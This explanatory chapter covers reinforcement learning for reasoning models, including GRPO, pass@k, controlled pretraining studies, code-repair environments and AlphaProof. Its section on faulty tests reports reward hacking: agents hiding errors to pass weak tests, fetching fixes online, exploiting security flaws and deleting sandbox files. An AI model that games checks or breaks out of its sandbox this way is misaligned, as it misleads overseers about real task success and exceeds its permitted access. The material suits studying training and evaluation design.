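The Chinese company DeepSeek set off much of this debate with R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues explain that they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek did use hand-prepared examples for R1, the more polished model it released at the same time. R1-Zero started from a network pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from random weights.

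The model earned one part of the reward for a correct answer and the other for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. It also received a short instruction to think before answering, but it earned no reward for thinking in any particular way.

DeepSeek updated the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer,

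$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. It makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. Because the method compares answers with each other, it does not need a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do, as Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, point out.

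Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare correct answer has a strong effect.

The best-known result is on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January paper and to 77.9% in the *Nature* version. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%.

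R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model went back over its work more often. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as frequent during training. In one answer, the model interrupted its working to note an "aha moment". DeepSeek said this self-checking emerged from the right incentives, without anyone teaching it.

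The model was not rewarded for checking, so this looks like the sort of by-product that the reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts. But the model was already far from a random start, since it could solve nearly one in six AIME problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning. A network with random weights, choosing from 100,000 tokens, would have one chance in $10^{50}$ of writing a particular ten-token string. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that AlphaZero learned without imitation but that this is not yet practical for language models, because a randomly initialised one would almost never earn a reward.

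### Why a problem that always fails teaches nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through what GRPO does when every answer in a group is wrong. All the rewards are 0, so their average is 0 and every $r_i - \bar r$ is 0. (In practice, programmers add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Every advantage is therefore 0, and the update for that problem is

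$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to problem $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to raise that probability. A group of 16 answers that are all wrong or all correct gives no signal, so even 16 failures do not push the model towards trying something else.

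A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in a group of 16 attempts about 81% of the time. With a 1% chance this drops to 15%, and with a 0.1% chance to 1.6%. In the corridor with 20 forks, an agent turning at random would need about 65,000 groups on average to produce a success.

Pretraining therefore determines which problems a model can start learning from. That set can grow during training, because getting better at easier problems may enable the model to solve harder ones, but the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, however many times it tries.

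### Self-checking in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training*, sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. They found that its answers contained self-checking, including "aha" moments, before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's self-checking was not reliably associated with better answers.

Some of the growth in answer length may have come from the algorithm. The original GRPO averages its update over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100. This encourages longer wrong answers. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the averaging, wrong answers grew less.

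The base model's habits may have come partly from other AI systems. In the supplementary material to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. To address this concern, the team also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, released shortly before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored well above the standard fine-tuned version.

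Tan and colleagues offer another reason to think the habit is easy to bring out. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a variant of reinforcement learning that only makes wrong answers less likely and leaves the question out of the update. After 20 training steps, the model wrote 6.54 times as many reflective passages. Twenty steps is very little training for building a new habit, so the model presumably had it already.

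Base models differ in how often they check their own work before reinforcement learning starts. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, applied the same reinforcement learning to two models of similar size, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Qwen ended up solving about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already verified its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did.

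The team then primed Llama by training it on a small set of examples that displayed these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Priming worked about as well when the examples reached the wrong answer, as long as they showed the right behaviours. Llama's main problem was evidently a lack of checking and backtracking rather than a lack of correct solutions, and a model with 3 billion parameters was large enough to benefit from these behaviours after being trained on them.

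### Random rewards and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be very informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding correct ones by about 29. The same spurious rewards did little or nothing for most Llama models and for OLMo, a fully open model family.

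Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, and this limit tends to favour tokens that are already likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model usually does. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, which seems to help it reason accurately even though it cannot run the code. It did this in about 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards.

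*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model did so about 4% of the time. Qwen did this for none of the problems published after its release. On generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data, only accurate rewards improved its performance.

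Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that remembers a solution still has to produce it, and a change of style might help it do so. Either way, a higher score on a well-known test after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the reward taught the model any mathematics. Comparing the result with that of a random reward would be an easy check, but many experiments on Qwen models omitted it.

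### What pass@k measures

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them has largely turned on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@100 is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A model that seems unable to solve a problem in ordinary use may therefore solve it fairly reliably given 100 attempts and someone who can recognise a correct answer.

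For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how this average can rise for small $k$ and fall for large $k$. Take a set of just two problems, with these chances of success per attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | 93% |
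| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who wants a single answer is much better off with the trained model. But it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models at small $k$, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at $k = 128$. The team concluded that current methods mostly make the model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce.

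Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues read some of the base models' successful answers to hard problems and found at least one valid solution to most of those problems, so guessing doesn't explain the whole effect.

It is also unclear how large $k$ can get before success within $k$ attempts stops being evidence that the base model has an ability. Random turning in the 20-fork corridor has a pass@5,000,000 of about 99% without any knowledge of the route. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve almost any problem. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, and the usual limits of 128 to 1,024 are a practical choice.

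### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The starting model failed every attempt at some of the puzzles, while the trained model solved them almost every time. But the starting model had already learned from solutions written by R1, so it was not a plain base model, and nobody can say exactly which puzzles its training had covered.

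To study combinations of skills, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented functions that rearrange strings of letters in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model then solved problems with longer combinations than it had trained on.

Wang and colleagues give a simple account of how this can happen. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% raises that probability to $0.7^5$, or 17%. A problem that seemed impossible becomes solvable without the model gaining any new single-step skill.

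They tested this with four invented notations. In one, the model adds forward and backward movements whose distances are written in base 7, with letters for digits. Reinforcement learning used only single-operation problems, and the test used problems with two to five operations. Before training, a model had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on the problems that improved this much was about 60%.

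At a success rate of 0.24%, a model would have a 27% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the models could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally before the training. One reason pass@k can fall is that training raises the average reward without protecting every skill. In this experiment, the Llama and Gemma models (Gemma is Google's family of open models) got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

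Cai and colleagues used a curriculum to try to get models to solve problems they previously couldn't. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on solutions written by a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but they failed in 38 cases that a base model had been able to solve.

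The teacher's solutions are demonstrations, so these gains did not come from reward alone. The starting scores also look suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 0.0% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, while Tan and colleagues report 25.7% for the same model. The curriculum may have partly restored an ability that the test set-up had suppressed, such as finishing within the allowed length.

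### Arithmetic problems with a known history

Researchers cannot settle the question with commercial models because they cannot tell what the pretraining data covered. Since December 2025, several teams have instead pretrained small models on data they controlled completely.

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems from diagrams of how quantities depend on each other, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not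 count.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Yue, Chen and colleagues had found the same result in real models. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the training range. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond the pretraining data, and the base model still solved them occasionally. Training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, with gains both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less useful, as one would expect if most groups of answers contained no success.

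Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the two camps had measured different things. Pretraining thoroughly covers the material in standard mathematics and programming tests, so reinforcement learning can add little at high $k$. The experiments that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

The next experiment varied the pretraining data. The model saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, say a zoo, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another, say a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to them. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

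One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens. But the model had never seen a hard problem in the school setting before reinforcement learning, and many of its correct solutions to the hardest ones had a different structure from those it had learned in the zoo setting.

The team also studied mid-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict text but on data closer to the problems used in reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. Using most of the computation for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked best on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training explains why Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning. They point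 to later work in which Llama models caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning data.

These were tiny models trained on one kind of task, so the thresholds of 1% and 11 to 14 operations will not carry over to larger ones. The researchers also knew exactly where the edge of the model's ability was, because they had built the difficulty scale. With real problems, someone has to find that edge by sampling many answers, then find or write enough problems near it.

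### New shortcuts in an invented language

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task that let them classify every step the model wrote. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for expanding each symbol into a longer string. If one rule expands c into ae and another expands a into bc, the string bae contracts to bc and then to a. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. During reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to contract it to the symbol it came from. The reward was 1 if the steps were in the right format and the last symbol was correct, and 0 otherwise.

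The answer could be at most 256 tokens long. On the easiest problems, a solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. On the next level it is one step too long, on the next two steps, and so on, so the model needs some kind of shortcut. The team trained on the first three levels and tested on five, with 16 problems in each. This is how often the base model succeeded:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
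|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The base model failed all of its 32,768 attempts on levels 4 and 5 together. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts.

The model did this by inventing shortcuts. At first it only got better at single contractions. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to merge several contractions into one, writing bae → a directly, and by about 12,500 rounds these merged steps outnumbered single ones. Later it also learned to carry out independent contractions at the same time. None of these combined steps had appeared as a single step in pretraining. The model reused the same shortcuts rather than finding a new one for each problem.

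The reward didn't depend on whether each step followed the rules, so answers with invalid shortcuts would also have earned it. The team compared GRPO with a method that keeps only the successful answers and trains the model to imitate them. Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid steps. When a successful answer happens to contain an invalid step, the model learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also lowers the probability of anything more common in failed answers than in successful answers to the same problem, which usually includes invalid steps.

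Pretraining also affected whether models learned shortcuts. Models that had seen few contractions in a row never learned them reliably. In one test, the team matched the overall share of contractions to that of a more successful model but kept them scattered, and shortcuts again failed to develop properly. A model apparently has to be used to taking two steps in succession before it can combine them into one.

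The length limit makes this result less dramatic than the zeros in the table suggest. With a higher limit, the base model could presumably have solved some of the harder problems one contraction at a time. Reinforcement learning gave it a shorter way to do something it could already partly do. The shorter method is still a new procedure by any ordinary standard, and people acquire a good deal of mathematical skill the same way, by turning a long derivation into a single familiar step.

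The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a far larger model with ordinary pretraining. The task was to simplify logic circuits written in symbols new to the model. It first learned single simplifications from examples, and then trained with GRPO on a final-answer reward. Before GRPO, it rarely solved circuits that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each, so its success still dropped fairly quickly as the circuits got harder. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where the team tested it.

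### Chess from human games, without search

Shen and colleagues used chess to study how much pretraining quality affects what reinforcement learning achieves. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, drawing on 54 billion tokens. They then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

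The researchers gave these models human games and examples of how to lay out a line of thought instead of AlphaZero's search and self-play. They wanted a convenient way to study how companies train language models rather than to build a strong chess player.

The models' error in predicting human moves turned out to be a very good guide to their results after reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between prediction error and later pass@1 ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 in size, and it grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. In other words, extra reinforcement learning did not wash out the differences that pretraining had left. The team summarised the pattern in a formula,

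$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - 20)$$

where $R$ is pass@1 after reinforcement learning with $C$ units of computation, $L$ is the prediction error after pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. A lower $L$ gives a higher $f(L)$, the score at $C = 10^{20}$. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $g(N,T)$ to the score, and $g$ is larger for models that saw more data, so better-pretrained models also improved faster. The formula holds only while scores are well short of their ceiling.

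Some of the computation should still go to reinforcement learning. For the smallest model in that comparison, with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A check with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

Reinforcement learning reliably raised pass@1 on the chess puzzles. In the larger models, however, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it. To find out why, the team compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some unlikely correct moves into the model's top three but also strengthened wrong moves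 that the model already favoured.

Shen and colleagues describe the unlikely moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning, but they counted any move with a probability below 5% as unlikely. A move with a 4% chance has a 48% chance of turning up at least once in 16 attempts, and is almost certain to turn up in 128. By Yue, Chen and colleagues' standard, finding such a move would count as selection. The same change can look like discovery or selection depending on the number of attempts, which is probably one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

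Training also led the models to consider more and better alternatives in their reasoning, but they hardly looked further ahead than before and still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

### When a correct step pays off

The controlled studies largely reconcile the two views. Reinforcement learning can increase what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts when three conditions hold. Pretraining must leave room for improvement, so tests of familiar material will tend to show only selection. Some of the training problems must be just hard enough that the model solves them occasionally, because the others give no signal. Pretraining must also supply the component skills in a form the model can combine.

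Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, add a condition that is easier to miss. They analyse a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For a given step and skill, they define a ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model uses the skill})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model does not})}$$

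Training makes the skill more likely at that step if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if $\rho$ is below 1. If the correct skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of training rounds that grows only with the square of the sequence's length. Otherwise, training can settle on a wrong sequence.

Both probabilities depend on how well the model handles the remaining steps. Suppose a problem has two steps, and doing both correctly always gives the right answer. After a correct first step, a weak model gets the second one right only 10% of the time. If it skips the first step and guesses, it is right 20% of the time. The ratio is 0.5, so training teaches the model to skip the first step, even though the only method that always works requires it. If pretraining had raised the model's success rate on the second step to 40%, the ratio would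 be 2, and training with the same reward would teach it the correct method.

AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from human play guarded against the same problem. In a reasoning model, better pretraining or a reward for correct intermediate steps can prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues added such a reward to their arithmetic problems, pass@1 on the longest problems rose by 4 to 5 points, but the program that issued the reward had to be given the correct value of every step.

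## Reasoning models: the problems, checkers and environments people build

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is simple, but someone has to supply the problem, the correct answer and a way to check whether the model's answer matches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges this, saying that better reasoning depends less on human annotation than on "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources".

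Checking an answer can be fairly easy in mathematics. R1-Zero had to give its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known correct answer. Even then, a programmer has to decide whether 0.5 should match 1/2. Checking is much harder when the task is to repair a large piece of software.

### From a bug report to a reward

Take a made-up example, an online shop whose software crashes when a customer opens an empty basket. A user reports the crash on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer then submits a fix, which sets the total to 0 and shows the message "Your basket is empty", along with a test that checks it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of reports and fixes and turned some of them into training tasks. For the shop, the process would go roughly like this:

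1. Hand-written rules and a language model filter the pairs. They keep those with a reasonable description of the problem, a matching fix and a test.
2. The user's report becomes the instructions. The model in training gets the code as it was before the fix, and doesn't see the fix or the test.
3. An AI agent builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software with everything it needs to run.
4. The agent applies the developer's fix and runs the tests. DeepSeek keeps the task only if at least one test that failed before now passes, and no test that passed before now fails.
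5. In training, the model edits the code and earns the reward if the tests pass.

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train V3.2, at most about one for every 80 pairs it had collected. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a similar effort, with over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Both projects automated most of the setup, which *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) calls slow and labour-intensive when done by hand. The user and the developer behind each pair contributed to the training without intending to, like the players whose Minecraft videos OpenAI used.

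The difficulty of the tasks also matters, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. *daVinci-Env* (2026) found that training only on tasks of suitable difficulty was significantly more efficient than training on the full set.

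### When the test is wrong

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts to fix the shop's software. Six fix the crash. Four hide it by making the program show a total of 0 whenever anything goes wrong, which would also hide real errors in other customers' baskets. The other six don't work.

A sound test would accept only the six proper fixes. A weak test that tries nothing except an empty basket would also accept the four that hide errors. A test that is too strict might require the exact words "Your basket is empty", which the user's report never mentioned, and accept only the one proper fix that happened to use them. With GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the attempts would get these advantages:

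| Attempts | Sound test | Weak test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six proper fixes | +1.29 | +0.77 | +3.87 for one, −0.26 for five |
| Four that hide errors | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Six that don't work | −0.77 | −1.29 | −0.26 |

The weak test reinforces hiding errors as strongly as fixing them. The strict test discourages five good solutions and strongly encourages a particular wording.

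DeepSeek's check in step 4 would miss both faults, because the developer's fix passes both tests. The check shows only that the tests accept one correct solution. Filtering by difficulty wouldn't help either, since success rates of 63% and 6% both look acceptable. If no attempt had used the right words, a filter would probably have removed the task as too hard. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

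The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions against both faults. It notes that vague instructions can make it hard to solve a task in the way the verifier expects, and that one language model judged whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour.

A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that looked up a solution online or found the fix in a later version of the same code. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and got answers from a service that supplies software packages. Others deleted essential files and crashed their own sandboxes. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on each sandbox and counted crashes as failures. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of an environment,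 and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

### What DeepSeek added to R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems that a program could check. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing and answering general questions. To make a more useful product, R1, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and trained it in four stages.

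1. Imitation of a few thousand curated examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people prefer readable answers.
3. More imitation, on the best answers from the previous stage mixed with examples of writing and other general tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the total as about 800,000 examples.
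4. More reinforcement learning, with additional rewards for helpfulness and safety.

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a network, called a reward model, to score answers for helpfulness. A second reward model learned from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Both were meant to reflect human preferences, but the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier AI model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared four times each.

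A reward model is easier to exploit than a fixed rule, so DeepSeek avoided using one for reasoning tasks. In the final training stage, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
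| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The curated examples made the model much better at following instructions but temporarily worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek blames on the small size of the set. By the end, R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on the science test. It scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1. So the extra human input did little for the model's performance on hard problems with checkable answers, but it made the model much more useful. Programming is an exception because it did improve, and DeepSeek attributes part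 of that improvement to the programming data in the third stage.

### AlphaProof: proofs that a program can check

In mathematics research the result is usually a proof, and comparing final answers can't show whether a proof is valid. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. The check doesn't depend on a proof's wording or method, and it rejects any proof with a gap.

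According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The proof assistant Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, since it computes what remains to be proved after each step and checks whether the proof is complete.

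People built much of what this depends on, including Lean itself and Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have spent years writing in Lean. A proof about prime numbers can use known results from Mathlib instead of starting by defining a prime.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, since mathematics has no equivalent of AlphaZero's self-play. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then learned, through reinforcement learning, to find proofs.

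A translation into Lean can go wrong, for instance by leaving out a condition. Such an error does less harm in training than a faulty software test, because a proof of a slightly different statement is still a valid proof. In a competition, it would mean solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that this took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the team acknowledges limits in handling other kinds of difficult problems.

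AlphaProof is strong evidence that a simple reward works well when the verifier is reliable. It also shows how much people have to build before they can use such a reward. Few fields have a verifier like Lean, and most of the tasks companies now want AI agents to do are in fields without one.

### Who builds the environments, and what they cost

An agent learning to do office work needs an environment to practise in. It might be given a copy of a spreadsheet program and told to make a table of revenue by region, or a copy of Airbnb and told to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates. A program then compares the result with the right answer, or sometimes another language model grades it against a list of criteria.

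Barber and Denain describe several kinds of organisation that build environments. Some are specialised startups. Companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI laboratories also have their own teams, which lets them keep their training priorities secret. Software companies such as Benchling, Shopify and Stripe have partnerships with the laboratories and probably help with environments for their own products.

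The prices vary widely:

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT agent. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Mechanize, one of the startups, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on a single task, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to make.

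Figures for total spending are much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from outside suppliers. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the second covers only part of the spending on environments. Either would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected research computing costs for 2026.

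Much of the money pays for expertise. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being good at writing prompts matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks. The interviewees apparently had less trouble finding experts than managing them and checking their work, which included making sure that contractors didn't have a language model write the tasks.

### Tasks written by machines

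Language models do write many tasks, with the laboratories' approval. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on four types:

| Type of agent | Tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Machine-written |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | Machine-made | Machine-written |

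For the general tasks, DeepSeek gave an agent a category, such as planning a trip. The agent filled a database with information from the internet and wrote tools for searching it, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution, and made the task harder step by step. In one example, the user wants a three-day itinerary with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. It is easy to check whether a plan meets all these conditions, even though finding one that does is difficult.

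DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. The remaining tasks were still hard. In a sample of 50, the model that had written them solved 12% on its first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

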